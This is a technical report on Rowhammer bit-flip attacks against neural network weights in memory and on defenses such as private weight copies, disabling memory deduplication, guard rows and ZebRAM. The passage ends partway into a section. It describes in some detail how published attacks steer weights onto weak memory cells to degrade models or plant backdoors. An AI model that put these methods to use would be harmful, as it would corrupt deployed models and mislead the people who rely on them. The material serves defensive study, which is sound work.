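# Memory placement and isolation defenses for neural network weights against Rowhammer

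## How Rowhammer reaches a model's weights

Rowhammer is a fault in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of nearly all modern computers. When a program opens certain memory rows very often, bits in nearby rows can change value even though nothing has written to them. A neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in DRAM while the network runs. An attacker who flips a few of their bits can wreck the network's accuracy or plant a hidden behavior in it. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the weights, only access to nearby rows. One family of defenses therefore controls where the weights are placed in memory.

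### Cells, rows and banks

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. The cells along one control wire, the wordline, form a row, which typically holds 8 KB in server memory. To read even a few bytes, the memory controller (the circuit that manages the DRAM for the processor) must open the whole row. It raises the wordline's voltage, and sensing circuits copy the row's contents into a buffer, where the controller reads or changes them.

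A subarray is a group of several hundred to about two thousand rows that share one set of sensing circuits. Many subarrays make up a bank, which can have only one row open at a time. Banks work independently, and a channel connects a group of them to the processor. Saxena, Wang and Daglis (2024), in *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation*, give typical sizes for DDR5 memory: a channel has two halves, each half controls up to 32 banks, and each bank has 128K rows of 8 KB, or 1 GB in total.

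The capacitors leak, and a bit survives for anywhere from milliseconds to hours, depending on the cell (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting RowHammer*). The controller refreshes every row at a fixed interval, usually 32 or 64 milliseconds, to restore the charge before the weakest cells lose their bits. This interval is short enough only if cells leak no faster than normal.

### How opening one row flips bits in another

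Opening and closing a row disturbs the cells next to it. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) summarize the cause in *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model*: charge traps, which are tiny defects near the wordline, capture electrons while the row is open and release them after it closes. Some of those electrons drift into a storage cell of the adjacent row and push a 1 toward 0, while traps on the other side of a cell draw electrons out of it and push a 0 toward 1. A single opening has almost no effect, but thousands between two refreshes can move enough charge for the sensing circuits to read the wrong bit.

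The attacker repeatedly opens one row of memory, called the aggressor row, to flip bits in another, called the victim row. Flips mostly occur in the rows directly beside an aggressor, though they can occur farther away. Bits flip much more easily in a victim row between two aggressor rows, because the electric field of one open row steers the electrons that the other has just released.

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of row openings between refreshes that flips a bit. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, trace its fall from 140,000 openings of a single row in 2014 to 4,800 openings of each of two rows in 2020. Measurements on DDR5 chips since then lie between 5,000 and 12,000. An attacker can exceed all of these thresholds, since about 620,000 row openings in one bank fit into a 32-millisecond refresh window. The 2020 figure comes from Kim and colleagues, who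 tested 1,580 chips with their accessible protections switched off. In all three memory types they examined, bits flipped after fewer openings in newer chips. In DDR4, the lowest threshold fell from 17,500 openings per row to 10,000.

Memory chips have a built-in protection called target row refresh, which tracks a few suspected aggressor rows per bank (typically 4 to 28, according to *Loaded Dice* (2026)) and refreshes the rows around them. Researchers have bypassed it on both DDR4 and DDR5. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. A stronger scheme that counts the openings of every row is now a standard, but Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes current DDR5 systems as lacking it. Google also considers today's error-correcting codes unable to catch the damage reliably, since they were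 not designed with an attacker in mind. Taneja and Qureshi point out that large cloud operators now reuse memory modules from retired servers, so vulnerable DDR5 modules may stay in service for more than a decade.

Only a small share of memory cells flip when hammered. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, hammered 128 MB of memory and found 381,962 weak cells, about 0.036% of the total. The pattern of weak cells differs between devices, and Fei (2026), in *ROBBIN*, attributes the uneven results of earlier attacks on networks to this variation. Tol and colleagues also calculated that, with 34 weak cells per 4 KB page, a search through 128 MB will almost certainly find a page with a weak cell at one required position. The chance falls to 3% for two required positions in the same page and 0.003% for three. An attacker who wants to flip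 a particular bit therefore has to get the weights placed in memory so that the bit is stored in a weak cell.

### From a program's address to a memory row

Programs use virtual addresses and never handle DRAM rows directly. The operating system divides these addresses into blocks called pages, usually of 4 KB, and maps each page to a page frame, a block of physical memory of the same size. The memory controller then converts the physical address into a channel, bank, row and column.

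Saxena and colleagues describe how, in this last conversion, the memory controller splits a 4 KB page into 64 lines of 64 bytes and spreads them over many banks, using a hash of address bits to choose the bank for each line. Opening a row takes time, but several banks can open rows at once, so a program that reads straight through a page waits less. All the lines in a page have the same row number, so if one is in row 1,000 of its bank, the others are in row 1,000 of theirs.

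A global row consists of all rows with the same number across every bank of a processor socket's memory. With one DDR5 channel of the size given above, a global row spans 64 banks and holds 512 KB, or 128 page frames. A 2 MB page may need more than one global row but occupies consecutive ones, while a 1 GB page does not.

The global row is a more useful unit of isolation than the bank. The operating system cannot give each user a separate bank because the memory controller spreads every page over many banks, and turning this off would slow memory access. But the operating system chooses the page frame, which determines the row number. If it knows the mapping, it can keep one user's rows away from another's in every bank at once.

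Targeting particular rows requires knowing how the memory controller maps addresses to them. *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) notes that AMD documents this mapping and Intel does not, although researchers have recovered Intel's from timing measurements. Memory chips then apply a second, confidential mapping, so consecutively numbered rows may not be physically adjacent. In some server modules, the two halves of one numbered row lie in different physical rows. A defense that separates rows by number without accounting for this can leave an attacker's row next to the weights it is meant to protect.

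### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The harm from a bit flip depends on the number format and the bit's position. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values, the exponent bits encode a whole number e, and the weight's magnitude is 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ times a number between 1 and 2 set by the fraction bits. For example, the weight 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its exponent bits are 01100, or 12. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11100, or 28, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 to 1.25 × 2¹³, or 10,240. Flipping the last fraction bit instead would change the weight to about 0.1564.

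Nearly every weight can become enormous if its top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, because that bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, and most trained weights are smaller than 1. During inference, the enormous value enters its layer's sums, outweighs the other terms, and affects later layers.

An 8-bit integer format limits the damage from a bit flip. Each weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, which the program multiplies by a scale that many weights share. If the scale is 0.01 and the stored number is 5 (00000101 in binary), the weight is 0.05. The sign bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives 10000101, which is −123, and the weight becomes −1.23. That is a large error for this weight, but a sign-bit flip always changes the stored number by exactly 128 and can never take it outside the format's range.

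*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of how single bit flips affect a network. It is now dated, since its models were image classifiers stored as 32-bit floats, but it overturned the belief, suggested by earlier work on random memory errors, that networks lose accuracy only gradually as errors accumulate. The team took 19 models and flipped bits one at a time, measuring accuracy after each flip. They tested every bit of every weight in the eight smallest models. Doing the same for the biggest, with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so they tested only exponent bits in the larger models, and for the largest only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights.

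In most of the models, 40 to 50% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. Most models also had a weight where a single flip reduced accuracy by over 90%. These percentages are high partly because they count weights, each of which has 32 bits, and nearly all of those bits are harmless to flip. According to Hong and colleagues, an attacker who flips a random bit of the image classifier VGG16 has a 1.32% chance of doing serious damage. In the five models where they compared directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

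They simulated Rowhammer using bit flips recorded from 12 real memory setups. An attacker with no control over where in the victim's process the flips landed still damaged VGG16 in 15.6 of 25 runs on average. Results varied widely with the memory, and the attacker succeeded in 24 runs on the weakest setup but only one on another.

Hong and colleagues also tried 8-bit weights on one small network, and the share of vulnerable weights fell from 49% to zero. But Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) show in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that models with 8-bit weights can still be vulnerable, because they keep a few small groups of numbers in a wider format. These include the biases that a layer adds to its sums and the factors that rescale values between layers. In their tests on the image classifier ResNet18, a random flip in one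 of these groups lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in the 8-bit weights. The 8-bit numbers make up as much as 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image and audio networks they tested, so accidental errors rarely hit the wider-format numbers, but an attacker can target them.

Such an attacker also depends less on finding a weak cell in the right place, because almost any flip in these groups will work. In simulations of memory with only one weak cell per hundred million, this approach reduced models to random guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three older attacks never did. On a real server with target row refresh active, Abumandour and colleagues brought the median accuracy of all ten models they tested, including four language models, to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing.

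Besides lowering a model's accuracy, Rowhammer can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen pattern in the input. Tol and colleagues did this to a small image classifier on real hardware. Flipping 10 of its 2.2 million bits made the pattern work over 92% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 89%. A user who checked only ordinary images could easily miss the change.

### The attacker's position

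The usual attacker in this literature is a co-tenant, meaning another cloud customer or another user of the same machine, who runs code with ordinary privileges on the hardware that runs the victim's model. Abumandour and colleagues assume that the victim's operating system and software are up to date and uncompromised, and that nobody tampered with the model during training. The attacker can read and write its own memory and query the model, but it cannot write to the weights.

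Tol and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's full architecture and weights, which is realistic for a published model, while Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the architecture. In both cases the attack corrupts only the copy of the model in memory, so checking the file on disk doesn't detect the attack, and the damage lasts only until the program unloads that copy.

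Saxena and colleagues use a stricter standard for defenses. They count an attack as successful if it flips any bit in another security domain, meaning a set of memory that outsiders must not disturb, such as the memory of a process or a virtual machine. This standard suits weights well because a defense that meets it does not have to predict which weights are sensitive, and the history of 8-bit models suggests that such predictions can be wrong.

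Most of this work concerns the CPU's main memory, but *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) also lists Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors (GPUs), where large models usually run.

### The four steps of an attack

A targeted attack on weights has to get through four steps:

1. **Find weak cells.** The attacker hammers its own memory and records which cells flip. This is slow but happens in advance; Tol and colleagues needed 94 minutes for 128 MB.
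2. **Place the weights on them.** The attacker steers the operating system into putting the victim's weights on a page frame with a weak cell in a useful position, a practice known as memory massaging.
3. **Hold the neighboring rows.** The attacker needs memory of its own in rows close enough to disturb the weights.
4. **Hammer.** The attacker opens those rows until the bits flip, before the next refresh restores the charge.

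Zhang and colleagues divide attacks slightly differently, into placement, hammering and exploitation of the flip, but every software defense in their survey likewise aims to stop one step. An attacker who precisely controls placement may need only one flip. An attacker without that control can still hammer blindly, as in Hong and colleagues' simulations, if it holds rows near the weights. Keeping attackers out of those rows therefore protects against more attacks than a defense against placement, which mainly stops attackers who need to flip particular bits.

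None of the placement defenses prevents the search for weak cells, since any user can test memory that it legitimately holds. They intervene later:

| Defense | Step it blocks |
|---|---|
| Ending shared copies of model files | Place: the attacker loses a way to choose the page frame that holds the weights |
| Guard rows | Hold: the rows nearest the weights contain no attacker data |
| Allocators that separate tenants | Hold: the attacker's memory and the weights lie in different regions |
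| Moving sensitive weight rows | Place: the weights leave the cells that the attacker prepared |
| Refreshing sensitive weight rows | Hammer: the cells regain their charge before a bit flips |
| Isolating weights in GPU memory | Hold: other tenants get no rows near the weights on the graphics card |

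## Page-cache sharing, memory deduplication and reused page frames

Attackers have used three ordinary features of Linux to influence which page frames hold a victim's weights, so that the weights land on weak cells. The page cache gives every program that maps a file the same physical copy. Memory deduplication merges identical pages that belong to different owners. Linux also reuses recently freed page frames in a predictable order. Operators can end the sharing if they accept higher memory use, but the predictable reuse of frames is harder to remove.

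Zhang and colleagues list other features that attackers have exploited for placement, such as the ability to create many processes and web browsers' graphics functions. Attackers used these to target kernel and browser data rather than weights.

### One file, one physical copy

When a program reads a file, Linux loads the contents into the page cache, a set of page frames in memory, and keeps them there after the program closes the file so that the next reader doesn't have to wait for the disk. A program can copy the cached data into its own memory, or it can map the file, which makes the cached page frames appear at addresses in its own memory without copying. Ten programs that map the same weight file therefore use the same page frames. File permissions still apply, so a program with only read access cannot write to the shared copy.

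Rowhammer gets around those permissions because it flips bits without any program writing to the page. When a program changes a cached page in the normal way, the kernel marks the page as modified and later writes it to disk. According to Tol and colleagues, a bit flip in the memory chip sets no such mark, so the damage goes unnoticed. The kernel keeps serving the damaged page to every program that uses the file, while the copy on disk stays correct.

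A checksum can miss Rowhammer damage to a model file in the page cache. It detects the damage only if it reads the file through the page cache while the damaged page is still there. It matches if the operator computes it before the attack, or after the kernel has dropped the damaged page and read the file from disk again. Restarting the model server may not remove the damage, because cached pages can stay in memory after the process that loaded them exits. An operator who suspects damage has to make the kernel drop the cached file before reloading it.

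Access to the same file also helps the attacker with placement. The attacker knows which page of the file holds a given weight and can read that page to make the kernel load it when needed.

Tol and colleagues planted their backdoor in this way. They needed the model and a small set of test images (128 for the small classifiers), but not the training data or administrator rights. Frames with weak cells at two required positions are rare, so they designed the backdoor to need at most one flip per page.

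TBT, an older backdoor method, needed 44 flips in a single page of the image classifier ResNet20, but only one of them was possible in the memory. As a result, the backdoor worked on 4.7% of images instead of the 95.4% expected if every bit could flip. Tol and colleagues spread their ten flips over ten pages and found a suitable frame for each. Their method also worked on ResNet50, a larger classifier that fills 5,750 pages. It needed 1,475 flips, and the backdoor worked on 96% of images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76% to 69%. Tol and colleagues report that hammering one row takes 0.4 seconds, so 1,475 flips take about ten minutes.

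### Moving a page that is already cached

A cached page normally stays in the same physical frame, so if Rowhammer can't cause a useful bit flip there, an attacker has to make the kernel reload the page into a different frame. Earlier attacks did this by allocating nearly all the machine's memory, but that can crash the system, and a defender can limit such allocations. Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017), in *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses*, instead filled the page cache with other files. On a Linux computer with 12 GB of memory, accessing about 5.5 GB of data evicted the target page in 2.68 seconds on average, and memory use barely rose. On Windows, eviction took 10.1 seconds.

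Each reload put the page on a fairly random frame. Over 57,000 reloads, it landed on 46,720 different ones. The attacker reloads the page until it lands on a frame with a suitable weak cell, which is slow. The whole attack, including the search for weak cells, took about 96 hours, or 44 hours with a variant that is easier to notice.

These tests targeted a program that grants administrator rights, not a neural network. Weight files should be easier to push out of memory, because Linux tends to drop cached data before cached program code. Limiting how much memory each tenant may claim therefore doesn't keep cached weights in place.

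Rowhammer attacks through the page cache still worked in November 2026. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) attacked image classifiers on an Intel desktop computer whose CPU and built-in graphics processor share one memory. The victim ran OpenVINO, Intel's software for running networks, and mapped the weight file instead of copying it, so the graphics processor read the weights directly from the page cache. The attacker pushed the cached pages out, reloaded the ones it wanted onto weak frames, and hammered them from the CPU.

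Across six combinations of model and number format, the backdoor worked on 88.9% of triggered images on average. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3%, down from about 92% before the attack. The attack placed every targeted page in its intended frame. The models filled between 66 and 23,678 pages, but the attacker had to control the placement of only 18 to 342 of them.

Wang and colleagues' attack depends on pausing the victim's process twice to get the timing right. On Linux, ordinary users can pause only their own processes, so giving each tenant a separate user account should block this version of the attack. Tol and colleagues did not rely on pausing the victim.

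### Deduplication across virtual machines

Separate files don't guarantee separate physical copies, because the machine may merge identical pages afterwards. Cloud operators have used this deduplication to fit more virtual machines onto one computer. In Linux, where it is called kernel same-page merging (KSM), a background thread scans memory for pages with the same contents, keeps one page frame, directs all the owners to it and frees the others. If an owner later writes to the page, the kernel first gives that owner a separate copy, so programs normally don't notice the merging. A Rowhammer flip changes the shared frame without a write, so the kernel makes no copy and the change reaches every owner at once.

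KSM scans only memory that a program has registered for merging. Within that memory, it merges only anonymous pages, which hold a program's own data, and not pages in the page cache. Disabling KSM therefore doesn't stop programs that map the same weight file from sharing its cached pages.

To the host computer, a virtual machine's memory is the anonymous memory of one process, including the part that the guest operating system uses as its page cache. If the host runs KSM, two tenants with separate virtual machines and disks can therefore end up sharing one physical copy of the same model file.

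*Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) used memory deduplication to control where a victim's data was placed in physical memory. The attacker filled a page in its own virtual machine with the same contents as a page in the victim's, and put it on a frame with a weak cell. When KSM merged the two pages and kept the attacker's frame, the victim's data lay on that frame. With two virtual machines of 2 GB each, KSM took at most about 200 seconds to scan all their memory.

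The attack corrupted login keys and software-update settings in the victim's page cache. *Memory deduplication the curse that keeps on giving*, an InfoconDB conference abstract, reports that the attack compromised the victim's login service in under ten minutes in 84% of cases.

Published weights meet the conditions for the attack by Razavi and colleagues, although they did not attack neural networks themselves. The attacker must know the full contents of the page to be merged, which rules out secret data but not a model that anyone can download. Their test machine had weak cells for 29,524 of the 32,768 bit positions in a page. Because of how KSM tracks merged pages, the attacker could flip only one bit per page, which is enough for the backdoor of Tol and colleagues. A victim who has retrained the whole model is harder to attack this way, since one changed byte anywhere in a page prevents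 the merge.

In 2016, Razavi and colleagues described deduplication as common practice in public clouds. A year later, Gruss and colleagues wrote that operators usually disabled it because of attacks like this one. The Linux kernel leaves KSM off until an administrator or a management tool starts it. Hosts that run KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, depend on this setting, while other hypervisors have their own sharing features, which need a separate check. A tenant inside a virtual machine cannot change the host's setting and has to rely on the provider.

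Writing 0 to the control file `/sys/kernel/mm/ksm/run` stops KSM from scanning but leaves already merged pages merged, while writing 2 stops the scanning and separates those pages.

Operators who need the memory savings could use VUsion, a safer design from the Amsterdam security research group VUSec. It puts merged pages on random frames, which stops the attacker from choosing the frame. The owners still share one physical copy, though, so a flip that lands there by chance harms all of them. VUsion slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 2.7% compared with KSM. With 16 virtual machines, it saved almost as much memory as KSM, with only 1% less merging.

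### Reused page frames

Waiting for a cached page to reach a weak cell can take days. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) shortened the attack to minutes by exploiting how Linux reuses memory. For each processor core, the kernel keeps a short list of page frames that programs on that core have just freed. The next program on the core to request a page gets the most recently freed frame, because its contents may still be in the core's fast cache memory. If an attacker frees a weak frame at the right moment, the kernel therefore loads the next page into it.

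The attack by Yao and colleagues still depended on a shared file. The attacker could map the victim's weight file, so it controlled which page of weights the kernel loaded next and could match pages to frames. The researchers tested 12 network designs for image and speech recognition, all with 8-bit weights, and reduced accuracy to random guessing with 2 to 24 flips. The choice of bits was essential, as 100 random flips in one of these networks lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Unwanted flips alongside the chosen ones weakened the attack.

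Unwanted flips are hard to avoid because hammering affects all the weak cells on a frame, not only the useful one. Roy and colleagues' ROBBIN therefore starts from a record of all the flips that a given memory module produces, rather than choosing bits first and then looking for weak cells to match. It then calculates which page of weights would serve the backdoor best on which frame, taking every flip on that frame into account. The attack uses the kernel's reuse of freed frames to place the pages accordingly.

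On three DDR4 modules from different makers, the backdoor worked on about 90% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. The number of pages that the attacker had to hammer was small, as these figures for 8-bit versions of two image classifiers show:

| Memory module | Tested pages with weak cells | Pages hammered, ResNet-20 | Pages hammered, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
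| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 16 | 48 |
| Micron | 36.7% | 14 | 23 |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 13 | 22 |

Roy and colleagues ran two older attacks on the same memory modules. OneFlip, which plans a backdoor around a single bit flip, reduced VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary images from 93% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, which a user would probably notice. Tol and colleagues' method kept accuracy high on the 8-bit VGG-16, but its backdoor worked only 63% of the time. Differences between memory modules thus hampered earlier attacks, and ROBBIN largely overcomes this problem.

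ROBBIN requires the attacker to know the weights and to have tested the memory that later holds the model. Roy and colleagues consider long-running services on fixed hardware the most likely targets. Moving a service to another machine would force the attacker to search for weak cells again.

### Giving each tenant a private copy

The direct remedy for page-cache sharing is for each tenant's program to copy the weights into its own memory instead of mapping the file. After that, a bit flip in the cached file does not affect the program's copy.

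Whether a program makes such a copy depends on the software that loads the model. In the experiments of Abumandour and colleagues, the machine-learning library PyTorch read the weights into the program's own memory, while the OpenVINO program in *BridgeHammer* mapped them. The common weight-file format safetensors supports mapping. llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, also supports it and has an option to turn it off. Servers such as vLLM usually copy the weights onto a separate graphics card, whose memory needs its own protection. An operator can check a running server on Linux by reading `/proc/<pid>/maps`, which lists the files a process has mapped.

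Some arrangements that look private are not:

- **Private mappings.** Linux offers a kind of file mapping that it calls private, but the program still uses the shared page frames until it writes to a page. A program that only runs a model never writes to its weights.
- **Second names and image layers.** Linux caches pages per file. Two tenants share page frames if their paths lead to the same underlying file, for example through a hard link or because their containers use the same image layer.
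- **Copies that KSM can merge.** Private copies of one model are identical, which makes them ideal candidates for deduplication. If the host runs KSM on that memory, ten copies can become one again.

A private copy can also contain errors, because a program reading the file copies any bit that has already flipped in the page cache. Comparing the checksum of the loaded weights with a known value catches this. Wang and colleagues found that such a check took 2.42 milliseconds for a model of 262 KiB and 206 milliseconds for one of 24.3 MiB. At the second rate, about 118 MiB per second, checking a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would take a little over two minutes. Their check ran once, just before the first inference, so it would miss any bit that flipped later.

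Removing other tenants' read access to the weight file prevents them from mapping it and loading chosen pages on demand. It doesn't hide the contents of a published model or prevent an attacker from filling the page cache until the victim's pages are evicted. The victim's program then reloads those pages, possibly into frames the attacker has just freed. Linux can lock pages in memory to prevent eviction, but locking doesn't affect which frames they first occupy.

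The main drawback of private copies is the memory they use. Eight billion weights of two bytes each take up 16 billion bytes, or about 14.9 GiB. Ten tenants that map the same file share one copy, while ten private copies take up 149 GiB, which is 134 GiB more. Giving each tenant a separate file to map uses just as much memory and more disk space. Storing the weights in 8 bits would halve these figures.

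If tenants only need answers from the model, operators can avoid keeping a separate copy for each tenant. A single server process can hold one copy and accept queries over the network, while the tenants' own code runs on other machines.

### Reserved memory, large pages and frames without weak cells

A private copy of the weights may still occupy page frames that other programs used moments earlier. To prevent this, an operator can reserve memory when the machine starts, before any tenant's code runs, and load weights only there. Linux can reserve a pool of large pages (2 MB or 1 GB each). Frames in the pool don't pass through the lists of recently freed 4 KB frames, so an attacker cannot free a vulnerable frame and have the weights loaded into it. This works only if untrusted tenants cannot use the same pool. Other programs also cannot use any reserved memory that the weights leave empty,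 and an attacker may still hold memory rows next to the pool.

Large pages make it harder to match particular bits to weak cells, because the contents of 512 ordinary pages move as one block. By the formula of Tol and colleagues, a match for one required position in a 4 KB page is almost certain in 128 MB of memory. With 2 MB blocks, the chance falls to about 6%, because the same memory has only 64 of them. For two required positions in the same block, it is 0.007%. Searching 16 GB would make a match for one position almost certain again, but the chance for two would still be below 1%. A model as small as ResNet20 fits into a single block, so all ten flips of the backdoor would have to match at once.

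Tol and colleagues nevertheless expect attacks on large pages to remain practical. The memory controller spreads a large page over ordinary rows, and the attacker can hammer the rows around each piece. At their density of weak cells, a 2 MB block would also contain about 17,400 such cells. This would be little help to an attacker who needs to flip a fixed set of bits, but would give plenty of choice to one who can adapt the attack to the available cells or use almost any flip.

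Automatic large pages, which Linux assembles from ordinary ones in the background, give less protection than a reserved pool. Razavi and colleagues found that KSM splits them up whenever it finds a matching 4 KB page inside. Large pages can also help an attacker learn which parts of its own memory are physically next to each other. Razavi and colleagues used this to find weak cells from inside a virtual machine.

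Roy and colleagues propose using the operator's control over placement differently, to keep weights off frames with known weak cells. The operator tests the memory in advance and excludes the weak frames when loading a model. On the Micron module, this restored the accuracy of the 8-bit ResNet-20 from 86% to 91% and reduced the backdoor's success from 95% to 62%. The trigger pattern alone misleads the undamaged network 62% of the time, so the remaining success doesn't come from flipped bits.

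This defense would keep weights out of 7.1% of the tested pages on the SK Hynix module and 60.9% on the Samsung module, though other data could still use those pages. On several older machines, Gruss and colleagues found that more than 95% of memory would be off limits. The operator's test must also find every weak cell that an attacker could flip. Roy and colleagues used a fairly mild hammering pattern and report that stronger ones flip more bits per page, so a test with the mild pattern could miss some weak cells.

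### Attacks on private copies

Private copies, separate files and read restrictions are designed to stop attacks that rely on sharing something with the victim. In November 2026, Abumandour and colleagues demonstrated an attack that doesn't need any sharing. The victim copied its model into private memory on a server running Linux 7.0. The attacker had no access to the model file and knew the network's architecture but not its weights.

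The attack works because a program that loads the same architecture requests memory in nearly the same order every time. The attacker loaded a dummy model of the same shape to learn when the victim would request memory for the small groups of wide-format numbers in which almost any bit flip does harm. The attacker then freed weak frames just before those requests.

Linux randomizes the addresses of a program's data, which made the attack less precise. In 40 trial loads of ResNet18, the sensitive pages took 79 different positions in the sequence of requests. But the attacker could spread its weak frames over the most likely positions and hammer all of them, without finding out which page had landed on which frame.

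With 32 weak frames, an average of 15.6 of ResNet18's 18.5 sensitive pages landed on them, and about 14 useful bits flipped per load. Language models were easier targets because their sensitive numbers fill whole pages. In Gemma-2-2B, about 30 of the 32 frames received a sensitive page, and about 125 useful bits flipped. Flips in the wrong place crashed the victim's program in fewer than 3% of runs. The attack took 24 to 32 seconds, while Yao and colleagues needed 66 to 96 seconds with a shared file.

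The attack's requirements suggest further defensive settings, although these have not been tested against it. The attacker must run on the same processor core as the victim, because each core has its own list of freed frames. Assigning tenants to separate cores would therefore prevent the attacker from using the victim's list, which is its most precise method. Their memory would still not be completely separate, since surplus frames from each list return to a pool shared by all cores. The attacker also times its actions using memory statistics that Linux shows to every user by default. Administrators can hide one user's processes from others with the `hidepid` option of the `/proc` file system.

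Abumandour and colleagues suggest changing the kernel to reuse freed frames in random order. This needs no new hardware, but it would slow memory allocation and leave free memory more fragmented. The attacker could also still hold rows next to the weights. An attacker who can use almost any flip in the sensitive pages could keep trying until one of those pages landed on a weak frame.

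## Guard rows around weight memory

An attacker who can't choose where the weights are placed may still hold memory right beside them. Guard rows prevent this. A guard row is a memory row that the operating system leaves unused. If an attacker hammers the closest row available, the bits flip in the guard row, where they do no harm.

Guard rows work without a record of which cells are weak. This is an advantage over keeping weights off frames with known weak cells, because such records are never complete. In *GuardION*, van der Veen, Lindorfer and colleagues hammered the same 4 MB of a phone's memory for 25 days and kept finding bits that had not flipped before.

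The guard has to be at least as wide as the blast radius, which is how many rows away from an aggressor bits can flip. If flips reach only the adjacent row, one guard row between the attacker and the weights is enough. If they reach two rows, it takes two. (Disturbance along the columns of a bank is a separate problem, which guard rows don't solve.)

### Half-Double and the second guard row

Early designs used a single guard row, assuming that flips occurred only in rows adjacent to the aggressor. Van der Veen and colleagues called this assumption sane because nobody had reported flips farther away and the physics made them seem unlikely. In 2021, Google's *Introducing Half-Double* reported flips two rows from the aggressor.

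*Half-Double* (Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2022) describes in full how an attacker can flip bits across a guard row. Suppose the attacker holds row 1, row 2 is a guard and row 3 contains the victim's data. Opening row 1 many times does not flip bits in row 3 unless row 2 also opens, but a few dozen openings of row 2 are enough.

The attacker doesn't need access to row 2 for this, because the memory chip opens it. Target row refresh, the chip's built-in protection, detects the hammering of row 1 and refreshes its neighbors, which opens them. An empty guard row that no program can reach thus becomes a second aggressor. On fully updated Chromebooks with both target row refresh and error-correcting codes, the attack gained control of the whole system in less than 45 minutes on average.

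A second guard row puts the weights out of reach of this pattern, but two may not be enough for all memory. Saxena and colleagues use two in their memory allocator, Citadel, and cite a 2023 study that recommends four. In *Siloz*, Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues (2023) also treat four as required for current server modules.

### ZebRAM: a guard beside every row

The most thorough use of guard rows is ZebRAM, which separates every data row from every other. Konoth, Oliverio and colleagues (2018), in *ZebRAM*, argue that the boundaries between trusted and untrusted memory are too blurred to defend, partly because programs share the page cache. Their prototype protects virtual machines and works as follows:

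1. **Alternate the rows.** The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, puts ordinary data only in even-numbered rows. The odd-numbered rows are guards. The processor's virtualization hardware presents the even rows to the virtual machine as one unbroken stretch of memory.
2. **Turn the guards into swap space.** Empty guards would waste half the memory. ZebRAM therefore offers them as swap space, where an operating system puts pages that programs haven't used recently.
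3. **Check every page that returns.** Before a page goes into a guard row, ZebRAM computes an error-correcting code for each 64-bit word. It can also compute a cryptographic hash of the page, which it stores in an even row. When the page comes back, the code corrects single flips, and the hash reveals any larger damage.
4. **Slow down access to the guards.** An attacker who could read the guard rows quickly would flip bits in the data rows. ZebRAM therefore keeps recently swapped pages in a cache in the even rows. The attacker has to push out the whole cache before it can read the same page from a guard row again.

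Konoth and colleagues wrote an attack tailored to this layout and ran it five times for six hours each. It caused 20,396 flips in the guard rows. ZebRAM detected all of them and corrected all but six, which had occurred in pairs within the same word. The team also spent 24 hours trying to hammer the guard rows through the swap space, and no bits flipped in the data rows.

The slowdown depends on whether a program's active data fits into the even rows. A standard set of processor benchmarks ran 4% slower with error correction and 5% slower with hashes added, mainly because alternating rows rule out large pages. With both checks, the web server nginx dropped from 182,000 to 166,000 requests per second.

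The redis database slowed down much more when its data filled 70% of memory. With error correction, it took 3.0 times as long as on an unprotected machine, and adding hashes raised that to 3.9 times. Leaving the guard rows empty and swapping to a solid-state disk instead made it 30 times slower.

Weights are poor candidates for swapping because a typical language model reads nearly all of them for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so the operating system can swap out few pages. With all checks on, fetching a 4 KB page from a guard row took a median of 9.9 microseconds in a deliberately demanding test. At that rate, reading 1 GiB of weights from guard rows would take 2.6 seconds per token.

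### The objection to storing data in guard rows

ZebRAM's single guard row is no longer enough because it leaves data rows two rows apart. Konoth and colleagues allowed for wider guards, but Saxena and colleagues argue that guard rows shouldn't hold any data on modern memory.

Checks can't always restore damaged data. Researchers have observed up to seven bit flips in a single 64-bit word. A hash detects such damage, but the page is still lost.

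The second reason is that the Rowhammer threshold has fallen, so a few thousand row openings can now flip bits. At 9.9 microseconds per page, about 6,500 reads from swap fit into a 64-millisecond refresh window, which is close to the range of the lowest thresholds.

ZebRAM's cache weakens this second argument, and Saxena and colleagues don't discuss it. On the test machine, the cache held about 10,000 pages. Replacing them all at the same rate would take about a tenth of a second, so an attacker could not fetch the same page from a guard row twice within one refresh window. The argument about lost data still holds. For weights, leaving the guard rows empty is simplest, because a large model needs so few of them.

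### Guarding only a small region

Two other defenses place guards only around memory that attackers can use for hammering, specifically direct memory access (DMA) buffers, which devices read and write without going through the processor.

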